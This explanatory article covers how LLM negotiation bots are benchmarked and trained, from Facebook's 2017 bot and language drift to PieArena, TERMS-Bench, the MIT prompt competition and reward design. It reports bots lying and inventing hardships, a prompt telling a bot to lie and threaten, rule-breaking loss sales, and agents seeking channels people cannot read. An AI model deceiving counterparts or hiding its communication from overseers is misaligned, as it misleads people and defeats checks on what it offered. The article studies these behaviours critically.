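When more than two parties negotiate, a deal can go through even if one of them would be better off without it. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a teaching exercise in which six parties negotiate over a large project such as an airport. One party proposes the project and another pays for it. The others include groups that would benefit, groups that would lose, and environmentalists who want stricter conditions.

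The parties must settle five issues, with 720 possible deals. Each party has a secret score for every option and a secret minimum total that it will accept. A whole deal can score up to 100 for each party. After 24 turns, the proposer puts forward a final deal. It passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including the proposer and the funder, so the funder has a veto. Only 55 deals can pass, and only 12 meet every party's minimum.

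With the best instructions the researchers found, six copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 reached a passing deal in 81% of games, but all six parties met their minimum in only 33%. In nearly half of the games, the passing deal left one party below its minimum. The proposer suggested a passing deal at some point in every game, so the other 19% failed because its final proposal was worse than an earlier one.

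The researchers can make the game harder by raising the minimum scores, without rewriting the story. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 30% when they cut the number of passing deals from 55 to 17. Being able to adjust the difficulty is useful because newer models soon master a fixed test.

Abdelnabi and colleagues also score individual messages. They compare each proposal's value to the party making it with its value to the whole group. They also count how often a bot proposes a deal below its own minimum, which is a simple arithmetic error, and how often it reveals its secret scores. GPT-3.5 revealed them in 25% of its public messages, and GPT-4 never did. A bot that reveals its scores may still get a good deal from cooperative partners, so its final points alone might not show the problem.

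### Beyond the deal rate

Some recent tests measure the total gains separately from how the parties split them. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) call the combined surplus the total pie and each side's fraction of it the pie share. In the earlier desk example, the seller earned $12 of a $30 pie, or 40%, when the price was $62 with delivery next week. At $70 with delivery today, she earned $15 of a $40 pie, or 37.5%. Her share fell even though she was $3 better off, so ranking the two deals by share alone would put the worse one first.

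A fair ranking of bots must also allow for the role each one played, because one side may have better alternatives or an advantage from speaking first. Zhu and colleagues estimate a skill score θ for every bot from all their games together. When bot *i* meets bot *j*, the share they expect *i* to get is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \theta_i - \theta_j + \text{first-speaker effect} + \text{role effect}$$

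If the two effects are zero, equally skilled bots should each get half of the pie, and a bot whose skill is 0.5 higher than its opponent's should get about 62%. In an ordinary win–loss ranking, a bot that took 51% would get as much credit as one that took 90%.

A bot's score in these games still depends on its opponent. A bot may earn more because it bargained well or because the other bot made a mistake, and the final points don't show which. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with TERMS-Bench, a test that replaces the opponent with a simulator. The simulator has a hidden price limit, a degree of urgency and a friendly, neutral or aggressive stance, and it follows known formulas to decide when to accept, make another offer or leave. A language model turns the simulator's decisions into messages but can't change them. Each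 tested model faces the same 1,800 price negotiations.

In a third of these, the buyer's limit is below the seller's, so the right result is no deal. A bot that agreed to everything would have a perfect deal rate elsewhere and fail here. The 13 models almost never made that mistake, with a single bad deal among 7,800 such negotiations. When a deal was possible, all but one of the models closed at least 95% of the time, but their earnings differed widely:

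| Bot | Deal rate | Share of surplus when agreed | Share over all negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69.9% | 69.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 72.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61.1% | 60.6% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52.3% | 52.2% |
| Fixed rule: concede 30% each time | 99.9% | 38.7% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 36.3% | 18.9% |

The last column is the product of the other two. Doubao had the highest deal rate of any model but kept much less of the surplus than Claude Opus 4.6. If the two limits for a desk were $30 apart, the difference would be about $5. The fixed rule, which moves 30% of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer, closed as many deals as Doubao but earned less than every model except the much older GPT-4o-mini.

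TERMS-Bench also measures how often a bot breaks the rules and how well it understands its opponent. The models estimate the simulator's limit, urgency and stance during the negotiation, and the researchers compare these estimates with the truth. Good estimates did not guarantee good deals, as Grok 4.20 made the most accurate ones but came ninth in share of the surplus. To find out why, the researchers gave some models the hidden information. Claude Opus 4.7 gained almost nothing from exact probabilities for each possible type of opponent, but when told the true type, it earned as much as the best strategy the researchers could calculate. GPT-4o-mini gained little even when told the true type, so its main weakness was acting on what it knew.

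The researchers control the simulator's words separately from its offers, so they could also test whether hints about its stance helped the models. All 13 models earned less when the messages contained such hints. Friendly messages seem to have led them to concede too much.

TERMS-Bench gets this precision by simplifying negotiation. Its main version covers only price, so it can't test whether a bot finds trades that help both sides, and a bot raises its score by leaving less for its opponent. The simulator also doesn't model resentment of hard bargaining, whereas people often refused to deal with He and colleagues' stubborn bots.

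### What the points leave out

Nearly all of these games end after one deal, so the score doesn't reflect how that deal would affect later ones. This matters to a company that buys from the same supplier every year. Suppose one bot wins 8 points in the 2017 game by wearing its opponent down, and another settles for 6 and stays on good terms. If the opponent refuses to play the first bot again but makes the same deal with the second, the second bot has 12 points after two games and the first still has 8.

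Chawla and colleagues tried to capture some of this by asking the campers how satisfied they were and how much they liked the other person. People who scored more points tended to be more satisfied, but the correlation was only 0.38, so points accounted for about 14% of the variation in satisfaction. Some campers were content with a poor score because they thought the other person's reasons were good. Small talk was associated with higher satisfaction and liking, though it earned no points by itself. They argue that points, satisfaction and liking should all count, especially when the same people will negotiate again.

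The scores also don't depend on whether the players told the truth. A bot that gets 10 points by pretending to want a worthless book, as Facebook's sometimes did, scores the same as one that gets them honestly. Private values make some lies easy to detect, because researchers can compare what a player says with the player's list. In one published conversation from 2017, a person turned down an offer, saying the ball "is not going to give me anything", when it was worth points to them. Such checks are harder in richer tasks. In CraigslistBargain, for example, a buyer pleaded for a lower price because of a very sick mother, a detail the task had not supplied.

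Zhu and colleagues therefore have a language model read the conversations and judge how often each bot lied and what reputation it would deserve. They checked these judgments against human ones, though they accept that some bias may remain. Bots that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share of the pie, as did bots with worse reputations. Both effects were small, at about 2 percentage points for a typical difference between bots, but they suggest that a ranking based only on points would slightly favour bots that lie more and have worse reputations.

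## How did Facebook train a bot to bargain in free text?

Current work on bargaining bots began with one that Lewis and colleagues trained at Facebook in 2017. Their bot used a single neural network to interpret messages, choose what to do and write replies, without translating sentences into codes as NegoChat did. The network learned to do all of this from recorded conversations and the deals that ended them. It is long obsolete because it learned English only from those conversations, but researchers still use much of the training method and still run into the problems that came with it.

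### Imitating people

The 5,808 conversations between paid workers covered 2,236 different combinations of items and values. The researchers kept 252 of these combinations out of training to test the bots on unfamiliar ones.

Facebook's researchers turned each conversation into two training examples, one from each player's side. In one conversation, the players were dividing three books, two hats and a ball. To the first player, each book was worth 1 point, each hat 3 and the ball 1. That player asked for the books and the hats, but the second player wanted a book too, and the first agreed. The first player's example starts with six numbers, the count and value of each kind of item. Next come the messages, each marked as written or read by that player, and finally the player's share, two books and two hats. The second player's example has the same messages with the markers swapped, and that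 player's own values and share.

From these examples the network learned to predict each word from the player's values and the conversation so far. Another part learned to work out, from a finished conversation, who got what. To bargain, the bot drew words one at a time from the network's predictions until it drew the marker that ends a turn, then waited for the other side. Because the network had learned to predict both players' words, it could also generate a whole conversation by itself.

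This imitator wrote fluently, partly because it copied messages from its training data. When it bargained with a copy of itself, 76% of its messages matched a training message word for word. Most of the others were also good English.

It also gave in too easily. In an example from Lewis's talk, the other side claims everything and the bot replies that this sounds good. One cause is that there are few ways to say yes and many ways to make a counter-offer, so a plain yes is often the most likely single message even when people usually don't accept.

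The researchers probably made this worse by doubling the network's raw score for each word before drawing one. Doubling the scores squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which favours common choices. Suppose people accept a certain offer 30% of the time, always starting with "deal", and otherwise start a counter-offer with one of 14 other words, each 5% of the time. After the squaring, the bot would start with "deal" 72% of the time.

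### Practising for points

Lewis and colleagues then used reinforcement learning. The bot started as a copy of the imitator and practised against another copy, which they froze so that it would not change as the bot improved. At the end of each practice conversation, every word the bot had written received a credit of

$$\gamma^{\,T-t}\,(r-\mu)$$

where *r* is the bot's score, *μ* is its average score so far, *T* is the length of the conversation in words and *t* is the word's position in it. The researchers set *γ* to 0.95, so later words get more of the credit.

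Suppose the bot has averaged 6 points and now gets 8. Its last word receives a credit of 2, the difference between the two, and a word 20 places earlier receives about 0.7. The training makes the bot's words slightly more likely in similar situations. If the negotiation fails and the bot gets 0, the last word's credit is −6, and the words it used become less likely. If the training didn't subtract the average, even a 2-point deal would make the bot's words more likely.

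The formula does not single out the message that won the points, so a foolish opening earns credit whenever the partner happens to be generous. These errors even out only over many conversations. The researchers used 4,086 practice conversations. After every four updates of this kind, they made one ordinary update on human conversations to keep the bot's English from deteriorating. Lewis noted in his talk that the method was sensitive to its settings.

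### Fifty simulated endings

Rollouts need no further training, because the bot uses them while it bargains. Before each turn, it drafts 10 possible messages. For each draft, it simulates five endings to the conversation, using its own network to write both sides, and calculates its score in each. It then sends the draft with the highest average score.

Lewis and colleagues illustrate this with a partner who offers the bot one book and wants to keep everything else. If the bot accepts, every simulated ending gives it a single book, worth 1 point. If it insists on all three hats, the partner gives in in one simulated ending, for 9 points, and offers two hats in another, for 6. The average is 7.5, so the bot refuses. (The illustration has only two drafts with two endings each.)

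The bot multiplies the points for each ending by the network's estimate of the probability that the conversation leads to that deal, because players who report different deals both get 0. For example, a 9-point ending with a probability of 80% counts as 7.2.

The researchers took the idea from game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which beat top players at the board game Go. A Go program is programmed with the rules, so every position it looks ahead to could occur in a game. But a bargaining bot has to predict what a person would say next, and the quality of its plans depends on how accurate those predictions are.

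### Eight points a deal

Lewis and colleagues tested four versions: the plain imitator, the imitator with reinforcement learning, the imitator with rollouts, and a combined version with both. When the opponent was the plain imitator, each addition helped. The combined version averaged 8.3 points to its opponent's 4.2 and closed 94.4% of its negotiations. It did much less well with people on Mechanical Turk:

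| Version | Deal rate with people | Bot's points per deal | Bot's points per negotiation | Person's points per negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 76.5% | 6.2 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.3% | 6.4 | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| Rollouts | 72.1% | 7.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| Combined | 57.2% | 8.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 |

The combined version earned the most per deal, but it closed so few deals that its average over all negotiations was only 0.572 × 8.0, or about 4.6 points. The plain imitator averaged 4.7 despite its weaker deals, and the version with only rollouts averaged 5.2. At 8 points a deal, the combined version would have had to close 65% of its negotiations to reach 5.2. (The paper gives no margins of error, so a gap as small as the one between 4.6 and 4.7 may mean nothing.)

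Lewis and colleagues nevertheless write that bots trained with reinforcement learning outperformed imitators in negotiations with people. These bots did earn more points per deal. They also did better relative to their human partners, and the combined version was the only one to finish ahead. But reinforcement learning lowered the bot's own overall average, from 4.7 to 4.3 without rollouts and from 5.2 to 4.6 with them. A client whose bot scores fewer points doesn't benefit from the other side doing even worse. Facebook's announcement seems to have relied on the same comparison with the partner when it said that the combined version "matched" human negotiators, because it got better deals about as often as worse ones.

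Bargaining harder also lowered the total score of the bot and the person, from an average of 10.5 points with the plain imitator to 8.8 with the combined version. The share of deals that were Pareto optimal rose from 66.2% to 82.4%, but that measure excludes failed negotiations.

### Why people walked away

The versions that bargained for points tended to make the same demand every turn, sometimes in different words. This could work, as in one conversation where the book was worth 6 points to the combined version, the hat 4 and the three balls nothing. The bot offered the balls in return for the book and the hat. When the person refused, it asked for the book and the hat again, and the person settled for the balls. The bot scored 10 points and the person 6.

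In a conversation from Lewis's talk, the bot asked for the balls and the hat four times in a row, whatever the person offered. The person asked, "Are you reading what I am saying?" and soon gave up on a deal.

Repeating a demand worked better on the imitator than on people, so it succeeded during practice, and the simulated endings predicted that it would succeed again. People often chose 0 points over giving in to such a partner. Those who stayed had to talk for longer, averaging 7.2 turns with the combined version and 5.3 with the imitator.

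Test participants may also have lost no money by turning down a 5-point deal, if the researchers paid them the same way they had paid the workers who supplied the training conversations.

Lewis and colleagues report that the combined version also annoyed people by sometimes starting a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then making a different offer. In human conversations these words usually come near the end, so the network may have predicted that a message containing them would close the deal.

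The researchers told the participants that they were dealing with other people, and few seem to have noticed that they weren't. Facebook presented this as evidence of the bots' fluent English. The 57.2% therefore reflects how people treat someone they think is a person who doesn't seem to listen. The experiment didn't test whether they might be more or less patient with a partner they know is a bot.

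Researchers still train bots against frozen partners and see some of the same effects. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model to sell, with OpenAI models as the buyers. They subtracted points for failed negotiations and penalised the sellers for moving too far from the original model. At the standard training setting, the smallest seller got more from each deal, but its deal rate fell from 93.9% to 90.9%, and its overall score barely changed. The three larger sellers improved.

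Tabacof and Joglekar also trained the smallest seller with updates ten times as large. Its score rose much more against a test buyer from OpenAI, whose models it had practised on, than against one from Anthropic. More than half of its messages now began with "I appreciate", and nearly all contained stray pieces of the code it used to record its offers.

### When both bots learn

Lewis and colleagues froze the practice partner because, when they let both bots learn, the bots' messages diverged from human language. This divergence is now called language drift.

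The training rewarded only points, so a message didn't have to be English as long as the other bot, which was also changing, responded to it usefully. Suppose one bot happens to repeat a word when it wants several hats, and the other happens to concede more hats when it reads the repetition. Both may then score well, and the training strengthens both habits. In an article quoted by Snopes, Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave a similar example of a bot saying "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Training against a frozen imitator makes such a code much less likely, because the imitator keeps responding as it learned to from human messages.

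The best-known sample appeared in The Atlantic in June 2017, and Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* reproduces it. One bot writes "i can i i everything else", and the other answers "balls have zero to me" and then repeats "to me" many times. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) interprets a similar line to mean that the bot will have three items and the other bot will have everything else. That may be right, but the sample doesn't include a final deal to check it against, and one of the bots writes almost the same line every time. A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this sometimes still ended in a deal. The linguist at Language Log thought the bots' exchange probably wasn't like a human language, but said there was too little information to tell.

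Some of the repetition may have had no meaning. The score did not depend on a message's length or grammar, so training did little to remove useless words once a bot had started writing them.

Facebook's researchers limited drift by freezing one bot and regularly updating the other on human conversations. Rollouts also carry fairly little risk of drift, because they only choose among messages that the network would write anyway. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) applied a similar idea during training, letting the reward change which of a language model's sentences a bot chose but not how the model wrote them. This reduced drift and gave the best results with people. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) instead copied the bot at intervals, trained the copy to do the task better, and then had the original imitate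 the copy's messages. This also reduced drift and made the bots better at their tasks.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proved some general results about drift in language models that reason in writing before they answer. They define the drift of a model π as

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

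where *P* is the distribution of what people would write in response to a prompt *x*. The quantity inside the brackets, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the model writes exactly as people do, and it grows without limit as the model stops using sentences that people would use.

Sullivan and Koller show that training by imitation limits this drift, but training that rewards only correct final answers doesn't, so the reasoning before the answer can turn into anything that still leads to a correct one. They also prove that any cap on drift lowers the best average score a model could reach. The proof doesn't establish how large the drop would be in practice, and for some tasks it may be very small. Their models don't bargain, but Facebook's two learning bots were trained in a similar way, because their reward also depended only on the result.

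Drift does not always occur when both sides learn. In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 play the game with books, hats and balls against itself. They ran up to ten rounds of 500 games, and after each round they trained the model further on the conversations in which a player had scored above average. Both players changed together, and the main experiments used no human conversations to prevent drift. The model came to use fewer different words but still wrote English that people could bargain with. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may have been too few for drift to set in, or that better language models may be less prone to it.

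Liao and colleagues' model also bargained with people, and its average score rose from 0.8 to 4.9 points. That is about the level of Facebook's much smaller bots, though the participants and their pay were different. They paid people 20 cents a point, so a failed negotiation cost people money. Almost all of the improvement came from reaching agreement in 76.5% of games instead of 13.3%. In games that ended in a deal, further training did not raise the model's score against people.

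### The bots that Facebook "shut down"

Facebook's researchers stopped some experiments because the bots had drifted from English and were no use for talking to people. Most people who heard of this experiment in 2017 were wrongly told that Facebook had shut down two bots because they had invented a secret language.

The first reports were fairly calm. The World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) called the language perhaps the most "baffling and thrilling" development for the researchers, but said the bots were no sign of an imminent singularity, when machine intelligence would outrun human control. Snopes describes how the story grew over the summer. On July 14 the magazine Fast Co. Design quoted Batra explaining that there had been "no reward to sticking to English language". The next day Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors that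 AI was an existential threat, and later reports made the researchers' decision to return to English look increasingly sinister.

By the end of July, news reports were saying that Facebook had become alarmed. The Telegraph reported that Facebook had shut down its robots, and a headline on the technology site BGR, quoted by Quartz, began "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and Australia's Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017).

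Batra called the coverage "clickbaity and irresponsible" in a post that Business Standard quotes. Lewis told Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." He explained that in some early experiments the researchers had rewarded the bots only for achieving their goal, and after thousands of conversations the bots were using words in ways that people wouldn't. The researchers stopped those experiments and used established techniques to keep the bots using English. Lewis said this was shutting down AI only in the sense that every AI researcher does so when they stop a job on a machine.

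Some of the corrections introduced new errors. The Register wrote that Facebook had found and fixed a software bug, but the program had worked as written, and the researchers changed how it was trained. Quartz suggested that "iii" might stand for "want" or "orange", but the game did not include any fruit.

The story came up again in early 2026, when bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels that people couldn't read. Kahn points out that these bots were no longer in training, so they could not have drifted into a code as Facebook's did. They were more likely repeating what they had learned from science fiction and human forums. Batra thought their training data probably also included coverage of the 2017 experiment.

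Kahn expects that bots that keep learning from each other while in use could develop codes that people struggle to read. A client who couldn't read a bargaining bot's messages would have no way to check what it had offered or promised.

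## How are large language models made to bargain?

Facebook's network had to learn English and bargaining from the same few thousand conversations. A large language model already writes good English and has learned from many texts about negotiation, so developers can concentrate on getting it to pursue one client's interests. The easiest method is to write instructions for it, called a prompt. Developers can also build a scaffold, software that takes over fixed steps such as tracking offers, or train the model further on negotiations.

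### Writing the instructions

To have a bot sell her desk, the seller would give it its role and tell it her minimum price of $50, the $5 of trouble that same-day delivery causes her, and what she will do if there is no deal. She would add that these facts are private. She might also advise it on style and tactics, such as how friendly to be and what price to ask first.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, used a long prompt that gave each bot a price limit and a formula for its surplus. The prompt banned any deal that would lose money and required the bot to calculate its surplus before accepting an offer. It also recommended opening with an ambitious offer and then making smaller and smaller concessions, which suggest to the other side that the bot is near its limit. The researchers think general-purpose models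 are poor bargainers partly because their original training rewards fluent, agreeable writing.

The largest test of such prompts is a competition that MIT held in February 2025. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had 278 people from more than 40 countries write instructions for bots, which negotiated with each other 180,098 times. All the bots ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the differences between them came from the instructions. Every prompt began with an instruction to "pretend that you have never learned anything about negotiation" and to rely on the entrant's advice.

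Entrants practised with the sale of a lamp, then competed in a preliminary round over the price of a table. After seeing the results, they could revise their prompts. The 197 bots in the final negotiated the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. Each bot met every other bot in both roles, so it negotiated 392 times per exercise and could not win by being drawn against weak opponents.

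The researchers judged bots on how much they earned, how much both sides earned together, what impression they left, and how few messages they needed. The impressions came from language models rather than people. In a separate check of 228 negotiations, a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with the participants' ratings, so such ratings are only a rough guide to how people would feel.

### Warm bots and ruthless bots

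Vaccaro and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 on warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and on dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own interests. A prompt could score high on both. Their estimates imply that 50 extra points of warmth changed a bot's average result as follows:

| Exercise | All negotiations | Only those that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|
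| Chair | +$3 | No clear effect |
| Job contract | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | +226 points | −90 points |

In the contract exercises, warm bots got slightly worse terms but reached more deals. A failed negotiation was worth only 500 points out of a possible 3,500, so the extra deals more than made up for the worse terms. The gain of 226 points is about 12% of the average rental score. Warmth would presumably have helped less if the bots had better alternatives to a deal. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that it may also help less when the other side has very poor alternatives, since that side may put up with rudeness.

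Dominance helped bots get a better price for the chair, with 50 extra points of dominance worth about $4 per deal. Vaccaro and colleagues write that dominance also raises the risk of an impasse, but their evidence is indirect. Dominant bots had longer conversations, and longer conversations more often ended without a deal. Dominance itself had no statistically significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four exercises, including the preliminary one.

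One entry, The Art of the Deal, had instructions to lie, threaten and never show weakness. In a published conversation, it was selling a chair that it could otherwise return to a shop for $40. The buyer could get a similar chair for $120, so the two had $80 of surplus to share. The bot called the buyer's offers laughable, refused to go below $140, and mentioned its $40 alternative twice. The buyer left, and other bots routinely walked away from it too, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026).

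Therapist 2.0, which scored 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance, did much better. It was instructed to build rapport above all, then use what it learned to get the best deal it could. In one conversation it kept asking about the buyer's plans for the chair and sold it for $126, with a small cushion. The buyer had already mentioned the similar chair for $120, so unless the cushion was worth $6, the buyer should have gone to the shop. Some of the warm bots' success may therefore depend on how easily GPT-4o-mini overlooks a better deal.

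The competition also can't prove that warmth caused the better results, because the entrants chose their own wording and the warm prompts may have been better in other ways. For example, one entry that scored 0 for both warmth and dominance read, in full, "Be the worst negotiator possible". A stronger test would add warm or cold wording to the same prompts at random. Entrants seem to have drawn the opposite lesson from the preliminary round, since their bots were on average colder and more dominant in the final.

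Being warm is also different from making concessions. In a tournament of five models that Bergemann and colleagues ran, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer. It had the lowest deal rate of any buyer, 86.4%, and got only 24.3% of the surplus in its deals. As a seller, OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times its minimum price and then came down quickly. It reached a deal in 95.6% of its negotiations and kept 77.0% of the surplus.

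### Preparing before the first offer

The overall winner at MIT, NegoMate, had instructions to prepare before negotiating. It first wrote a private analysis of its role, its goals in order of importance, the item, the range of acceptable prices and the other side's likely priorities. It then condensed this into a plan with an opening position, main arguments, concessions, a target, a bottom line and alternatives to offer. Its prompt also included instructions to keep these notes hidden and let the other side name a price first.

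NegoMate earned the most points in the contract exercises, left the second-best impression and came third for joint value. Its preparation is standard advice in negotiation courses, but people rarely have time to follow all of it. MIT Sloan points out that a person could not realistically prepare this thoroughly before each of nearly 400 negotiations. (Some other entries did well by manipulating rival bots rather than by bargaining better.)

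Chain-of-thought reasoning means writing out intermediate steps before giving an answer. Many newer models do this without being told, so an instruction to prepare probably gives them less of an advantage than it gave GPT-4o-mini.

NegoMate's notes didn't prevent simple mistakes. When it was selling the chair, its plan ruled out anything below $100, although its alternative was the shop's offer of $40. Later, the buyer's offer dropped from $100 to $90, and NegoMate replied that it accepted the offer of $100.

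### Handing steps to software

A scaffold can prevent that kind of mistake by storing every offer outside the model. Suppose the desk's buyer writes, "I could live with 62 if you deliver today." The scaffold has the language model turn this into a record with a price of $62, delivery today, and a note that the offer is conditional. Ordinary code then stores the record and calculates the seller's surplus, which is $62 minus her $50 minimum and the $5 of trouble, or $7.

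A planning step then decides whether to accept the offer or propose another, such as $70 with delivery today. The model writes a message stating the decision, and the code checks that the message contains the chosen price. If the planning step accepted $52 with delivery today, the code would block the deal because the seller would lose $3.

In 2018, He He and colleagues built a bot in which one part chose an action, such as proposing a price, and another part put it into words. This let them change the strategy without retraining the part that wrote sentences. Bergemann and colleagues note that bots of that generation had limited language because they relied on templates or on wording tied closely to the chosen action. Large language models remove that limit. Meta's Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy, combined a language model with a planning module, and Zhu and colleagues tested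 a negotiation scaffold in PieArena.

Checking deals in code matters because models sometimes break explicit rules. Bergemann and colleagues' prompt forbade the seller to go below its minimum price, but GPT-4.1 agreed to do so in 2.3% of the negotiations where no price could suit both sides, and in 11.5% of those against o3. The researchers' software recorded these sales but did not stop them. A single comparison in the code would have blocked them all, though it could not determine whether an acceptable price such as $51 was also a good one.

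Leaving too much of the bargaining to a fixed program can also reduce the number of deals. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier scaffold, OG-Narrator, in which a fixed rule sets the buyer's offers and the language model only supplies the words. The offers rise evenly from 50% to 100% of the budget, so a buyer with $80 to spend on a desk would start at $40 and reach $60 halfway through. Six recent models closed 36.2% of their single-product negotiations with this rule and 96.4% when they chose their own offers. The rule ignores the seller's behavior, and impatient sellers left before the offers became attractive.

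But two of the six models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored better overall with the rule despite closing fewer deals. The deals they made must have been much better, which suggests that they conceded too quickly without it.

### Training on examples, then on results

Prompts and scaffolds leave the model unchanged. Bergemann and colleagues also trained two versions of Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. One has 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the other has 14 billion.

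The researchers first had to make the results easy to score, because in free text it may be unclear whether "62" is an offer, a guess or somebody else's price. Their bots therefore send messages in ordinary language but make offers through separate codes. In each turn, a bot reasons privately and then takes up to three coded actions, such as making an offer, accepting one, sending a message, looking up past prices or quitting. Only a coded offer counts, so a bot can write "somewhere in the sixties" without confusing the software. NegoChat also used codes, but it had to extract them from what people typed.

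The first stage of training was imitation. A larger model, DeepSeek-R1, negotiated with itself over goods from Craigslist and Amazon. The researchers selected suitable negotiations and trained Qwen3 to reproduce each turn given the conversation before it. Lewis and colleagues at Facebook had also started with imitation, but they used conversations between people.

The second stage was reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1, which stayed fixed. Qwen3 played each negotiation eight times with the same item and price limits. The training then gave each attempt a credit of

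$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

where *R*ᵢ is the attempt's reward, *R̄* is the average of the eight and *σ* is their standard deviation. If the eight attempts to sell a desk fetch $60 on average, a sale at $70 becomes more likely in future and a sale at $55 less likely. Facebook's bot compared each score with its average over all previous negotiations, so it could earn credit for a mediocre result in an easy one. Comparing attempts at the same negotiation avoids this.

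The reward had four parts:

$$R = 0.5\,(\text{valid format}) + 0.5\,(\text{working code}) + 0.5\,(\text{consistent offers}) + \text{share of surplus}$$

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and the share of surplus is 0 if there is no deal. The first two parts give the model something to learn from before it can bargain. The third penalises it for accepting a worse offer than one it has already rejected, or for proposing worse terms than the other side has already turned down. As at Facebook, the researchers also tried to preserve the model's language, here by penalising it for moving too far from the version trained by imitation.

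The two stages had nearly opposite effects, as these results against GPT-4.1 show:

| Measure | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model as buyer: share of surplus in its deals | 22.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| Larger model as seller: deal rate when a deal was possible | 97.3% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
| Smaller model as seller: sales at a loss when no good deal was possible | 4.0% | 0.5% | 4.0% |

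Imitation taught the models to hold out for better terms. The smaller buyer clearly gained, because its deal rate also rose, from 53.5% to 69.8%. Its share of the available surplus rose from about 12% to about 28%, counting failed negotiations as zero. It improved most on cheap goods, where there is little room for error. Against o3-mini, a model not used in either stage, its share in the cheapest fifth of negotiations rose from 1.8% to 31.5%.

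The larger seller probably conceded too little. Its share per deal rose, but it closed fewer than half of its negotiations. Even if it had kept 68% of the surplus in each deal, the highest figure the researchers report for any trained seller's price range, it would have averaged about 34% over all negotiations, compared with 38% before training. Reinforcement learning, the second stage, then raised its average to about 40%. Bergemann and colleagues emphasise that this stage undid the gains of the first, which is true of the terms the models got, but it also reversed the fall in this seller's average share over all negotiations.

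### What the reward pays for

Bergemann and colleagues blame their reward for the second stage's eagerness to agree. The desk sale, with a seller's minimum of $50 and a buyer's maximum of $80, shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose a developer is training the seller's bot and considers four possible rewards:

| Outcome | Seller's surplus | Joint surplus | Nash product | 1 point per deal |
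|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $45 | −5 | 30 | −175 | 1 |
| Sale at $51 | 1 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| Sale at $65 | 15 | 30 | 225 | 1 |
| Sale at $79 | 29 | 30 | 29 | 1 |
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the reward is the seller's own surplus, the bot learns to push the price towards $80, stopping only where it would lose too many sales. A bot rewarded for the joint surplus would look for useful trades, such as delivery today, but it would get the same reward for selling at $45 as at $79, which makes it unsuitable for a client who wants a good price.

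The Nash product is highest at $65, where the two sides gain equally, so a bot rewarded this way gives up some of its client's money for fairness. The developer also has to set the reward to zero or less whenever either side loses, because otherwise a deal that hurts both could earn a positive reward. If the seller's minimum were $90, for example, each side would lose $5 on a sale at $85, and multiplying −5 by −5 would give a reward of 25.

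Giving the bot one point for every deal it closes is the worst choice for the client, because the bot gets the same reward for selling at $45 as at $79. The easiest way for it to close a deal is to accept whatever the buyer offers.

Bergemann and colleagues rewarded the bot for its own share of the surplus, but counted a deal at a loss as 0, not as a negative number. Selling at a loss, for example at $45, therefore earned no less than walking away. Only a deal could earn surplus points, so training pushed the models towards agreeing. Against o3-mini, the smaller model's rate of selling at a loss rose to 6.5%, higher than before any training. The larger model's rate stayed at or below 0.25% throughout, so a stronger model may be less sensitive to a flaw in the reward.

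Subtracting points for a failed negotiation, as Tabacof and Joglekar did, can cause a similar problem. If the desk seller's bot loses 10 points for failing to make a deal and scores one point per dollar of surplus, it does better by selling at $41 than by leaving. The penalty has in effect lowered the client's minimum from $50 to $40. It might still be useful for a bot that walks away too often, if separate code enforces the real minimum.

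*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) uses a reward that is positive for a profitable sale, zero for walking away and negative for a sale at a loss. This ranks the three outcomes as the client would.

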